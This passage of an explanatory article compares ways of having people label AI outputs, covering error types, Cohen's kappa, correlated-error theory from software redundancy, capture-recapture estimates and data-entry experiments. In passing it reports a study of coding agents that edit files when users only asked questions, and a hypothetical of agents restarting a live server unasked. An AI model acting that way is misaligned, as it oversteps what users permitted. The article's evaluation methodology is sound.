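# Two-person review of AI outputs: what independent double labelling catches, and the errors a shared rubric lets through

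## How two-person review of AI outputs works

In two-person review, two people label the outputs of AI systems by hand. An output can be a chatbot's answer to a medical question, a summary of a document, or the full log of a coding agent's session. The reviewers read each output, judge it against a set of written rules (the rubric, also called a codebook in research papers) and record the judgement in a file. In read-and-record review, they sit together. A caller reads the output and states a verdict, a recorder writes it down, and at some point they swap roles. In independent double labelling, they label the same outputs separately, without knowing each other's labels, and compare them afterwards. Both methods aim to remove mistakes in writing down verdicts and in reading the output or the rules.

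One reason people label by hand is to score a model. Chatbots' free-form replies about dental implants, for example, won't match an answer key, so somebody has to read them to judge how often the advice is sound. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots as Sources of Implant Dentistry Information for the Public*, two consultants each gave 180 responses a score from 1 to 5. RAND, the American research institute, reports that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks of this kind.

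The other reason is to audit an automated grader. Large evaluations produce more text than people can read, so researchers often give the rubric to a second language model, an "LLM judge", and have it label everything. They compare its labels with human ones on a sample. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses for this purpose, and a second expert labelled 100 of those again without seeing the first expert's labels. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that the human labels may themselves be unsound, which would undermine the check. Wrong human labels can make a good judge look bad or, more worryingly, hide a bad judge's errors.

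### From screen to spreadsheet

A small audit of this second kind shows where wrong labels come from. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether coding agents do more than their users ask for. In one scenario, a simulated user asks only "how" and "why" questions and never requests a change, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent changed something anyway. To check the judge, a human annotator relabelled ten transcripts. The rubric defined overeager behaviour as "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering".

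In a hypothetical example of the transcripts that caused trouble, a user asks why some code is slow. The agent explains and also rewrites a comment in the source file. The reviewer notices the edit in the log, checks it against the rubric, decides "behaviour present" and enters a 1 beside the transcript's number in the spreadsheet.

A recording error occurs when a reviewer reaches the right verdict but enters it wrongly, for example by deciding "present" and typing 0, or by typing the 1 on the row below. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), where people corrected models' transcriptions of a page from an 1887 directory, one corrector accidentally left every field of one entry blank. The models had got part of that entry right, and the sheet's character error rate was higher after the human correction than before it.

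Judging can also go wrong, as it did in the audit of coding agents. The annotator and the LLM judge disagreed on three of the ten transcripts, each time because the agent had edited only comments, Markdown text or a context document. The annotator had tacitly treated such edits as too minor to count, but the rubric contains no such exception, and Lim and Neo concluded that the annotator had misread it. This is an interpretation error, in which the reviewer misreads the output or misapplies a sound rubric. A similar case appears in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), whose two authors regraded ten transcripts of chat-based exams without seeing the machine's grades. They were two grades apart on one transcript, in part because they disagreed over whether to average the grades for the portions or to go by the weakest portion, which was the stated policy.

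A rubric error exists before anyone opens the transcript. Suppose the researchers had wanted to catch only agents that alter how a program behaves. The clause about editing files would then count a corrected typo in a comment as overreach. Every reviewer who applied the clause exactly would enter the wrong label, and so would an LLM judge using the same rubric. Judges usually do use the same rubric as the human reviewers. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect norms of research integrity, three annotators labelled 997 responses with the decision rubric that the LLM judges had used. Lim and Neo meant their definition to be strict, so on their account the rubric was sound and the human was mistaken. But the same three labels could count as interpretation errors or as corrections to a bad rubric, depending on what the researchers set out to measure, so the spreadsheet alone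 isn't enough to tell which they are.

Sorting errors by source therefore takes a separate step. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives a fixed procedure for cases where a model's label differs from the human reference label. A reviewer takes five to ten documents with the same error pattern and checks whether the written codebook gives a clear basis for labelling each one.

- If the rule clearly supports the human label, the model made the error.
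- If the rule clearly supports the model's label, or if similar documents carry inconsistent human labels, the problem lies in the reference labels.
- If the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent in a way that clearer wording would repair, the codebook is defective.
- If only a new substantive criterion would resolve the case, the researchers have a decision to make about what they are measuring, and rewording will not make it for them.

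Tai and Li revise a codebook only when the same problem with a clause recurs in most of the documents reviewed. Their procedure does not separate human recording errors from interpretation errors. Nobody could do so from the label alone, because a mistaken 0 looks the same whether the reviewer misjudged or mistyped. Written reasons help to tell them apart. Annotators in *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, had to justify each judgement briefly. Through analysis and follow-up interviews, the researchers traced disagreement on 696 of 1,908 instances mainly to ambiguous definitions rather than hard cases.

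Some outputs do not contain enough evidence for a reviewer to judge them. Lim and Neo's annotator marked two transcripts from another scenario "can't tell" for this reason. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study that extracts data from clinical text, calls this "source ambiguity" and separates it from annotator error and extraction error. It treats source ambiguity as a limit on the accuracy that any method could reach, and adding reviewers does not raise that limit.

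### Four ways to divide the work

Take a batch of 100 outputs, each of which gets a pass or a fail, and two available reviewers, A and B.

The simplest arrangement uses only one reviewer, who reads each output, applies the rubric and records a verdict. For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one rater labelled 105 responses this way, in sessions of 75 and 30. The rater and the automated pipeline gave the same label to 72 of them. Most of the disagreements were in one category, safe help, where they differed on 22 responses, 15 of which the pipeline labelled plain compliance. One set of human labels cannot establish whether the rater was too generous there or the pipeline too harsh, and the paper notes that its check does not establish agreement across human annotators.

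There is also a reasonable case for using a single reviewer. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), a practitioner's guide, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, as the definitive voice on quality. This eliminates conflicts between annotators, which helps when the expert's taste is the standard. But when a label is meant to report a fact about the output, disagreement between annotators is evidence that a label may be wrong, and a company with only one annotator loses that evidence.

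Read-and-record review with a swap halfway gives each output only one judgement. A reads output 1, applies the rubric and says "pass"; B types the verdict and, if the pair are careful, reads the entry back. After output 50 they swap roles, and B calls outputs 51 to 100 while A types. Output 17 therefore has only A's judgement and output 80 only B's, though the swap can give the impression that two people checked everything. The recorder may catch slips, and the caller can keep looking at the output instead of hunting for the right row, but callers can also misspeak and recorders can mishear.

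The swap also means that if A is stricter than B, the first 50 outputs will look worse than the last 50. If one model's outputs come before another's, this difference in strictness will look like a difference between the models. Shuffling the outputs beforehand prevents that, and a large gap between the halves is then at least a hint that the two people judge differently, though it doesn't show on which outputs. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes criteria drift, the finding by Shankar and colleagues (2024) that people refine their criteria as they grade. Timing therefore matters too, because B takes over as caller after hearing A's criteria settle for 50 outputs.

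A recorder who also reads the output and is free to object is closer to being a second judge, but still hears the first judge's verdict before forming their own.

No published AI evaluation appears to describe a caller and a recorder, and the closest examples divide the work differently. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, one researcher put the questions to each model and another verified the responses before recording the results. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, two reviewers assessed the outputs independently and then agreed on a consensus. A third person was present to resolve disagreements and record decisions.

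Read-and-record review gives each output two judgements if the reviewers do a second pass. In the first pass, reviewer A calls out a judgement on each of the 100 outputs while reviewer B records. In the second, B calls and A records on a fresh sheet. They then compare the sheets. A difference means either that they judged the output differently or that one entry is a slip, and a second look at the output will often show which.

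B typed every one of A's verdicts, so if B remembers that output 17 passed, B's own verdict on it is not independent of A's. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because the relevant experiments concern suggestions from machines. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites work by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment before giving their own usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators on AI-assisted labelling, and caution that on subjective tasks, where several answers are plausible, reviewing a model's labels can change the resulting distribution of labels. Those annotators had the suggestion in front of them, whereas B has only a memory of A's verdict, which presumably fades over a long batch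 of dull outputs and lasts better for a few strange ones. Waiting some days and reshuffling the order would weaken the memory, but A, who is present as recorder and knows the first verdicts, may still influence B by visibly reacting.

Independent double labelling with adjudication removes the shared room.

1. A and B receive the same 100 outputs and the same rubric, and each has a private sheet.
2. Each labels every output without seeing the other's labels or discussing cases.
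3. Somebody merges the sheets and compares them row by row.
4. Where the labels match, the shared label goes into the final file.
5. Where they differ, an adjudicator, usually a third person, looks at the output and decides.

*Can large language models be trusted?*, which tested chatbot answers about perinatal depression, follows this pattern closely. Two clinicians scored the answers independently without knowing which model had written each one, and a third reviewer, a senior physician, settled their disagreements.

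Step 5 varies a good deal, and some versions are better than others. For *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), two authors checked labels that AI tools had helped to produce, and a third author, who had led the pipeline behind those labels, adjudicated. The adjudicator worked from the annotators' sheets and the source documents without the answer keys, which gives some protection. The two dental consultants discussed their differences and drew up one consolidated sheet. In *Peers4U* (2026), two experts revisited every message on which their scores differed by more than one point and adjusted the scores until they were no more than one point apart. Agreement has to be measured on the ratings from before that meeting, and the paper reports those figures. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) had three people code the same fifty transcripts without preparation, after which one of the three,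 who had written the codebook, adjudicated by a written rule set. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) has the oddest arrangement. Two people labelled independently and then discussed their disagreements. If they still could not agree, a majority vote decided among five labels: theirs, the original dataset's, and the predictions of two language models that were themselves under evaluation.

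In papers that report double labelling, it often covers only part of the data, and a single reviewer handles the rest. The two authors who checked the AI-assisted labels split most of the work, but both reviewed the same 20 cases and 15 links between documents. In the study of user disagreement, 100 of 320 responses had second labels.

The procedures also differ in cost, and here the comparison is unkind to read-and-record review. Count one reviewer-turn each time one person is occupied with one output:

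| Procedure | Judgements per output | Reviewer-turns for 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | 1 | 100 |
| Read-and-record, swap halfway | 1 | 200 |
| Read-and-record, second pass | 2, the second open to memory of the first | 400 |
| Independent double labelling | 2, made separately | 200, plus adjudication |

A pair who do two full passes together use twice as many turns as a pair who label separately, and their second judgements are less independent. The number of turns doesn't measure time, though, and a recorder's turn may be restful.

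### Agreement, reliability and validity

When two reviewers label each output, we can check how well they agree and consider what their agreement shows. Reliability is whether reviewers give the same label to the same output, and validity is whether the label measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues, following the political scientists Adcock and Collier, link reliability to random error, which scatters repeated measurements, and validity to systematic error, which pushes them all in the same direction. Two reviewers who both label every edited comment as overreach are reliable, but their labels are valid only if editing a comment is in fact overreach.

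The usual measure of reliability for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960. Raw percentage agreement flatters reviewers when one label is common, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree on most outputs without reading them. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose the 100 outputs come out like this:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
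|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 outputs, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each reviewer passes 90% of the outputs. If each had handed out passes at that rate at random, both would pass an output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

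κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Here, 90% agreement comes out as only 0.44, which is reasonable if the purpose is to find bad outputs. At least one reviewer failed 15 outputs, but both failed only 5 of them, so the two reviewers mostly flagged different ones.

Higher percentage agreement therefore doesn't always mean a higher kappa. Lim and Neo's annotator and LLM judge agreed on only 70% of ten transcripts but also had a kappa of 0.44, because the transcripts were more evenly divided between the two labels and chance agreement was about 46%. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six human raters agreed with an LLM judge 86.7% of the time, slightly less than the pair in the table, but kappa was 0.71. Kappa also depends on the mix of outputs in the sample. *Peers4U* notes that 85.5% of its experts' individual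 ratings were 4 or 5, and that this bunching may partly explain why kappa was only moderate while raw agreement was high.

Training can raise agreement. The evaluators in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* repeated a calibration exercise on 20 reports until they reached consensus and a kappa of at least 0.7, and only then scored the models' readings of blood counts. This sensible practice shows that the evaluators had learned to apply the criteria in the same way, but they could have learned to apply poor criteria just as consistently.

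Kappa does not measure whether the labels are correct. It would still be 0.44 if every pass on both sheets were changed to a fail and every fail to a pass. Adjudication does not check correctness across the whole set either, because the adjudicator sees only the 10 outputs on which A and B disagreed and never opens the other 90. *Quality Action Assurance* (2026) reports a similar problem in clinical examinations in virtual reality. Examiners' scores agreed well, at roughly 0.65 to 0.86 on another chance-corrected scale, yet 73 of 120 transcripts of examiners thinking aloud contained at least one factual error about what had happened. The error rate probably does not carry over to AI outputs, since examiners of a live performance work partly from memory and a reviewer can reread the output, but two reviewers can still agree closely and be wrong.

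## How much error a second reviewer can remove, in theory

A second reviewer is less useful the more often both reviewers get the same output wrong. If there are only two possible labels, their wrong labels match, so the output never goes to an adjudicator.

In the simplest case, each reviewer mislabels any given output with probability p, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The chance that both are wrong is then

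P(both wrong) = p × p = p²

If two reviewers each mislabel 5% of outputs and their errors are independent, the chance that both mislabel the same output is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. In 1,000 outputs, one reviewer would mislabel 50, and two would agree on a wrong label for only 2 or 3. The second reviewer would therefore expose 95% of the first one's mistakes. With three or more possible labels, the pair would catch slightly more, because two reviewers who are both wrong may pick different labels.

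A second reviewer can remove a lot of error for the time the review takes, but this depends on the two reviewers' errors being independent. Having them work in separate rooms isn't enough to ensure that.

### When some outputs are harder than others

Software engineers worked out why in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several people separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978 and notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models make them cheap to produce. Engineers hoped that programmers working separately would make different mistakes.

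Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that program versions written independently still tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others.

Their argument carries over to reviewers easily. Imagine all the people a company might have hired to label a batch. For a particular output x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those people who would mislabel it, which we can call the output's difficulty. If we pick two reviewers at random and keep them apart, the chance that both mislabel x is θ(x)². Averaging over the whole batch gives

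P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here p is the average difficulty, which is also the error rate of a typical single reviewer, and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across outputs. A variance can't be negative, so the joint error never falls below p². It equals p² only if every output is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that reviewers never mislabel one half of the outputs, and mislabel each output in the other half 10% of the time. The average error rate is still 5%, but the joint error is

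½ × 0² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.005

which is double the 0.0025 that independence would give. If A got an output wrong, the output must have come from the hard half, so B's chance of getting it wrong is 10% and not 5%.

How much error a second reviewer removes depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee give an example where the effect is small. Two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If we choose the condition at random and toss both coins, they both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if the tosses were independent. At the other extreme, if everybody mislabels the same 5% of outputs and nobody mislabels the rest, the joint error is 5% and a second reviewer removes none of it.

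Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example where a second program helps much less than independence would predict. Four possible programs face five inputs, and the easiest input, which none of the programs gets wrong, turns up 99% of the time. A program picked at random fails 0.58% of the time, and two programs picked at random both fail 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail only about 0.003% of the time. The second program therefore succeeds in only a little over a third of the cases where the first fails. Many batches of AI outputs probably look more like this than like the half-and-half case, with a large majority of easy outputs and most of the mistakes concentrated in a few hard ones.

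Recording errors are probably more independent between reviewers than interpretation errors. Reviewers are about as likely to enter the wrong label by accident on a simple output as on a hard one, so a second person should catch nearly all such mistakes. Interpretation errors are more likely to cluster on long or borderline outputs, and the second reviewer will often misjudge the same ones.

Correlated errors also raise agreement, which makes them harder to notice. With two possible labels, reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

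agreement = 1 − 2p + 2 × P(both wrong)

At a 5% error rate, two reviewers agree on 90.5% of outputs if their errors are independent, 91% if errors occur only in the harder half of the outputs, and 100% if both mislabel the same 5%. The last case has the highest agreement, but also the most wrong labels that both reviewers agree on.

One remedy is to choose reviewers who find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller's 1989 extension of the model, which Littlewood and colleagues describe, lets each version come from a different method of development, with its own pattern of difficulty. The joint error becomes

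P(both wrong) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where the covariance is positive if A and B struggle with the same outputs and negative if one tends to be strong where the other is weak. If A errs only on the medical outputs in a batch and B only on the legal ones, they never err together. Engineers have applied the idea to the flight-control software of the Airbus A320. It is less help against a mistake in something that both reviewers rely on, such as the rubric.

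### A test of independence

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In two earlier experiments, researchers had treated an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could easily have missed faults that the versions shared.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid giving unintended hints. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, a different set for each student, before it entered the experiment.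 The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested 28th program, which they called the gold program.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, where independent failures at the observed rates would have produced about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

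About half of all the faults turned up in two or more programs. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, which counts against a shared lecturer or textbook as the cause. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in pure mathematics but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification, which they had revised after difficulties in an earlier experiment.

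The shared faults therefore correspond to interpretation errors, because the rules were sound and several people misapplied them in the same way. The experiment was not designed to detect the equivalent of a rubric error. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that they would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, including the gold one, though they thought such a fault very unlikely.

The tenfold figure doesn't carry over to reviewers. They probably err more often than these programs did, and the higher the error rate p, the smaller the maximum ratio of joint error to p². At a 5% error rate, the joint error can be at most 20 times p². Reviewers' errors are also presumably a little less correlated, because a person may read the same clause differently on different days, while a program repeats its mistake on the same input. But reviewers, like the programmers, can make the same mistakes without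 ever speaking to each other.

The result has also given N-version programming a worse reputation than it deserves. Littlewood and colleagues point out that Knight and Leveson later examined every trio of the 27 programs, using majority voting. The trios were on average about ten times as reliable as the single programs, though some trios were considerably worse than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues also report an experiment in which professionals built the software to commercial standards, and a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. A second opinion with correlated errors is still worth having, though it helps less than p² would suggest.

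### Errors with a common cause

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, difficulty is a matter of degree. Reliability engineers have a cruder model for cases in which one event makes every component fail at once. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen define these as multiple failures with a shared cause, and warn that they can undo the effects of redundancy. Two pressure gauges protect a boiler if one gauge breaks, but not if a technician has set both to the same faulty reference. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists miscalibration among its typical examples, along with vibration, contaminants and improper maintenance.

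The beta-factor model splits each component's failure probability, q, into two parts. A share β comes from the common cause and the rest from causes peculiar to that component. The model also has a strong simplifying assumption, which PTC's *Beta Factor Model* spells out: when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. For two components,

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

PTC's version leaves out the second term, the chance that both fail separately, because it is usually small. With q = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.005 and the second about 0.002, so both components fail with probability 0.007. The chance that all components fail is 0.0051 with three components and 0.005 with ten, because extra components shrink only the second term.

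A faulty rubric is a common cause of error for both reviewers. It is also the extreme case of uneven difficulty, because θ is close to 1 on the outputs it mislabels.

### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose reviewers must label each of 1,000 outputs pass or fail. The rubric, correctly applied, gives the right label for 940 of them and the wrong label for 60. Each reviewer makes recording errors on 1% of outputs and interpretation errors on another 4%, and so departs from the rubric on 5%. We assume these departures are random and independent, which likely overstates how much a second reviewer would help in practice. The rates are illustrative.

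Because there are only two labels, a reviewer who departs from the rubric on one of the 60 outputs where it gives the wrong label will choose the right one by accident. Errors on those outputs therefore need to be calculated separately from errors on the rest.

A single reviewer gets 940 × 0.05 = 47 outputs wrong through their own mistakes and 60 × 0.95 = 57 wrong by following the rubric, for a total of 104.

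This estimate for read-and-record review with a halfway swap assumes that the recorder catches every recording error but never objects to a verdict. The caller's 4% of interpretation errors therefore remains, which gives 940 × 0.04 = 37.6 wrong labels from misjudgement and 60 × 0.96 = 57.6 from the rubric, or about 95 in all. With two people present for the whole batch, the method removes about 9 of 104 errors. The swap does not change the total, because each output still gets only one person's judgement.

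A second pass with the roles reversed and the same adjudicator as in the next case would reduce the total from 95 to about 61 if B had forgotten all of A's verdicts, but would leave it at 95 if B repeated them.

If two reviewers label independently and each departs from the rubric on 5% of outputs, both depart on the same output with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. Suppose every disagreement goes to an adjudicator who applies the rubric perfectly. Of the 940 outputs that the rubric labels correctly, 940 × 0.0025 = 2.35 end up with wrong labels because both reviewers made a mistake. Of the 60 that it labels incorrectly, 60 × 0.9975 = 59.85 stay wrong, because the label comes out right only when both reviewers depart from the rubric. The final file therefore contains about 62 wrong labels.

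| Procedure | Wrong labels if the rubric is sound | Wrong labels if the rubric mislabels 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | 50 | 104 |
| Read-and-record, swap halfway | 40 | 95 |
| Double labelling, perfect adjudicator | 2.5 | 62 |

Double labelling removes 95% of the errors with a sound rubric and about 40% with the faulty one. A single reviewer using a sound rubric would finish with fewer wrong labels than two reviewers and a faultless adjudicator all using the faulty one.

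Agreement between the two reviewers gives no warning of this. They agree when both follow the rubric or both depart from it:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

This calculation doesn't include the number of outputs that the rubric mislabels, so agreement is 90.5% whether that number is 60 or zero. Cohen's kappa, which is calculated from the same agreement figure, can't be used to distinguish the two cases either.

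The two reviewers agree on 905 outputs, and 56 or 57 of these have the wrong label, nearly all because the rubric is wrong. In about six of the 95 disagreements, the rubric is wrong and one reviewer has reached the right label by misapplying it. The adjudicator applies the rubric perfectly and so overrules that reviewer every time.

The beta-factor model comes close to these figures. Each reviewer gets 104 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and 57 of those errors come from the rubric, so β is about 0.55. If the reviewers' errors were independent, their 10.4% error rates would produce about 11 shared errors per 1,000 outputs. The beta-factor formula gives 59, which is slightly too high because it ignores the chance that a reviewer gets an output right by accident despite the common cause.

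Uneven difficulty adds few errors to those that double labelling misses here. If the reviewers' own mistakes all fall in one half of the batch, at a rate of 10%, and the rubric's errors are spread evenly, double labelling leaves about 64 wrong labels, compared with 62 if the reviewers' mistakes are also spread evenly.

### Why a third reviewer barely helps

If a third person also labels all 1,000 outputs, and the adjudicator takes every output on which the three disagree, all three depart from the rubric together with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 outputs. The number of wrong labels falls from about 62 to about 60. Removing these two errors requires the third reviewer to read 1,000 outputs and the adjudicator to read about 143 instead of 95.

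Three reviewers who decide by majority vote, with no adjudicator, end up with about 66 wrong labels. This is slightly worse than the pair's total, but that total assumes a perfect adjudicator and would be higher with a real one.

A third reviewer removes more errors when reviewers are unreliable. If each departed from the rubric on 20% of outputs, double labelling with the perfect adjudicator would leave about 95 wrong labels and triple labelling about 67. The number of wrong labels would still not fall below 60.

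Eckhardt and Lee derived the general limit for majority voting. As the number of versions grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on inputs that fewer than half of the possible versions get wrong, and almost certain to be wrong on inputs that more than half get wrong. In one of their hypothetical cases, the failure rate can't drop below 5 in a million however many versions there are. In another, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises as more are added, though it stays below that of a single version.

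The 60 outputs in our example are of the second sort, because 95% of reviewers would mislabel each of them. A single reviewer would label about three of the 60 correctly by chance, and a majority of three reviewers would label fewer than one correctly. Adding reviewers therefore removes accidental slips that happen to produce the right label, as well as those that produce a wrong one.

### Estimating the faults that both reviewers missed

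Two reviewers' results can also be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, made this estimate for two proofreaders who read the same proofs separately, and the method also works for two reviewers who search a batch of AI outputs for faults.

Say that A finds 40 faults and B finds 30, with 24 in common. Between them they have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46. A caught 24 of the 30 faults that B found, or 80%. If A catches 80% of faults in general, then A's 40 are 80% of the total, so about 50 faults exist and 4 were missed. In the general form that Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* writes out, where A and B are the two counts and C is the overlap,

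total faults ≈ AB / C = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

missed faults ≈ (A − C)(B − C) / C = (16 × 6) / 24 = 4

Biologists call the method capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many of the marked ones are in a second catch. Demographers had a version by 1949, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its first use in software inspection to 1992. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) built a mathematical model to estimate how well the formula performs.

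The estimate relies on assumptions that reviewers can easily break. Polya called the independence of the two proofreaders essential. If they specialise in different faults, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. False alarms also raise it, because they add to each reviewer's count but seldom to the overlap.

The assumption that every fault is equally easy to find is harder to defend. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* raises this objection to a related model, noting that most readers spot "adn" and "hte" far more easily than some other misprints. When faults differ in difficulty, both reviewers tend to find the same easy ones. The large overlap makes them look more thorough than they are, so the estimate is too low.

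Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested how much this matters in practice. They used inspections by software professionals at NASA of requirements documents that each contained 15 to 29 defects, all known to the experimenters beforehand. Six to eight people inspected each document. The researchers grouped their results into smaller hypothetical teams and compared each team's estimate with the true count. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. Briand and colleagues recommend a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but even that doesn't make an estimate from two people reliable. If two reviewers search in much the same way, the 4 missed faults in our example are better read as a minimum.

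Faults that the rubric doesn't name are the extreme case of faults that are hard to find. Suppose the 50 faults are files that coding agents edited without permission, and the agents also restarted a live server 20 times, which the rubric doesn't mention. If both reviewers keep to the rubric, neither records the restarts. A still finds 40 faults, B still finds 30, and 24 of these are still shared, so the estimate remains 50 faults with 4 missed. In fact there are 70 faults, and the reviewers missed 24. Adding reviewers or using a better formula would leave the estimate near 50, because nobody following that rubric would have a reason to record the restarts.

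## Experiments on reading aloud and recording

The worked example with 1,000 outputs assumed that a recorder catches every recording error. No published experiment appears to have tested this on AI outputs, with or without a swap of roles, but researchers have tested similar arrangements on medical forms, student data, printed proofs and ballots. In nearly all of these tasks the right answer is already on the page, and in many, people check existing entries rather than produce new ones. The experiments are a fairly good guide to recording errors but a poor guide to interpretation errors, which arise before the recorder has anything to write down.

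### Typing twice and reading aloud

The most informative experiment is *A comparison of error detection rates* (Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues, 2003), which tested two ways of checking typed records on 560 forms from a Japanese register of kidney transplants. In the reading aloud method, which data managers in Japan often use, one operator reads the typed entries out while another follows on the original paper form. In double data entry, the main alternative, an operator types each form a second time, and any mismatch between the two versions points to an error.

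Two operators first typed the forms, which the researchers had divided between them at random. They made errors in 358 of 104,720 fields, a rate of 0.34%. The researchers then tried each checking method in two versions, one with the operator who had typed the form and one with a different operator. These are the shares of errors detected:

| | Same operator | Different operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 39.9% | 59.5% |
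| Double entry | 69.0% | 88.3% |

The table shows that changing the method raised the detection rate more than changing the operator did. Switching from reading aloud to double entry raised it by about 29 percentage points, whether or not a different operator did the checking. Bringing in a different operator raised it by 19.6 points with reading aloud and by 19.3 with double entry. Operators who retyped their own forms therefore found more errors than different operators who read aloud.

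A different person looks more valuable if we count the errors missed. With double entry, the original operator missed about 111 of the 358 errors, and a different operator missed only about 42. With reading aloud, the number missed fell from about 215 to about 145, a much smaller proportional drop.

Double entry took 74.8 hours in total, 29% longer than the 57.9 hours for reading aloud. It found 48% more errors with a different operator and 73% more with the same one, so it found more errors per hour.

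A likely reason for the gap is that double entry doesn't rely on anyone noticing an error. The operator types the values from the form again, and a mismatch appears if the first entry was different. In reading aloud, someone has to hear each value, compare it with the form and spot the rare error. At an error rate of 0.34%, that person hears nearly 300 correct values for every incorrect one, and their attention presumably drifts.

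Each reading may have involved only one person. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues say in a 2011 conference poster, *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, that the Japanese study used speech synthesis software. That would explain how one operator could use a method that normally needs two. If so, the 59.5% is the result for one person listening to a machine, and an attentive human reader might have caught a few more errors.

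The 88.3% figure is also lower than it would be if the two operators' mistakes were independent. In that case, a second operator with the same error rate would go wrong on only about one of the 358 fields that the first had got wrong, but about 42 errors escaped. Recording errors were correlated here, even though they ought to be the most independent kind. Kawado and colleagues' figures don't show why so many errors escaped, but an untidy digit on a paper form could mislead both operators, and the checker may have resolved some mismatches wrongly.

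The recorder's read-back is the step in read-and-record review that most resembles reading aloud. If it catches 59.5% of recording errors rather than all of them, read-and-record review would remove about 5 of the 104 wrong labels in the worked example instead of 9. This adjustment is rough, because a caller who has just spoken a verdict may notice a wrong read-back more easily than an operator halfway through a long form. But the Japanese checker had the right answer on paper, while the caller has to remember the verdict because the output doesn't have "pass" or "fail" written on it.

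### Students checking a spreadsheet

Psychologists at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, have run several experiments of this kind. The researchers typed the contents of 20 paper data sheets into a spreadsheet, put in deliberate errors, and asked undergraduates to find and correct them. Each student watched a training video, practised on five sheets and then used one of these methods, chosen at random:

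- In double entry, the student typed all the data again and a program pointed out mismatches.
- In visual checking, the student silently compared the paper with the screen.
- In solo reading, the student read the paper aloud and compared it with the screen.
- In partner reading, a member of the research staff read the paper aloud while the student checked the screen.

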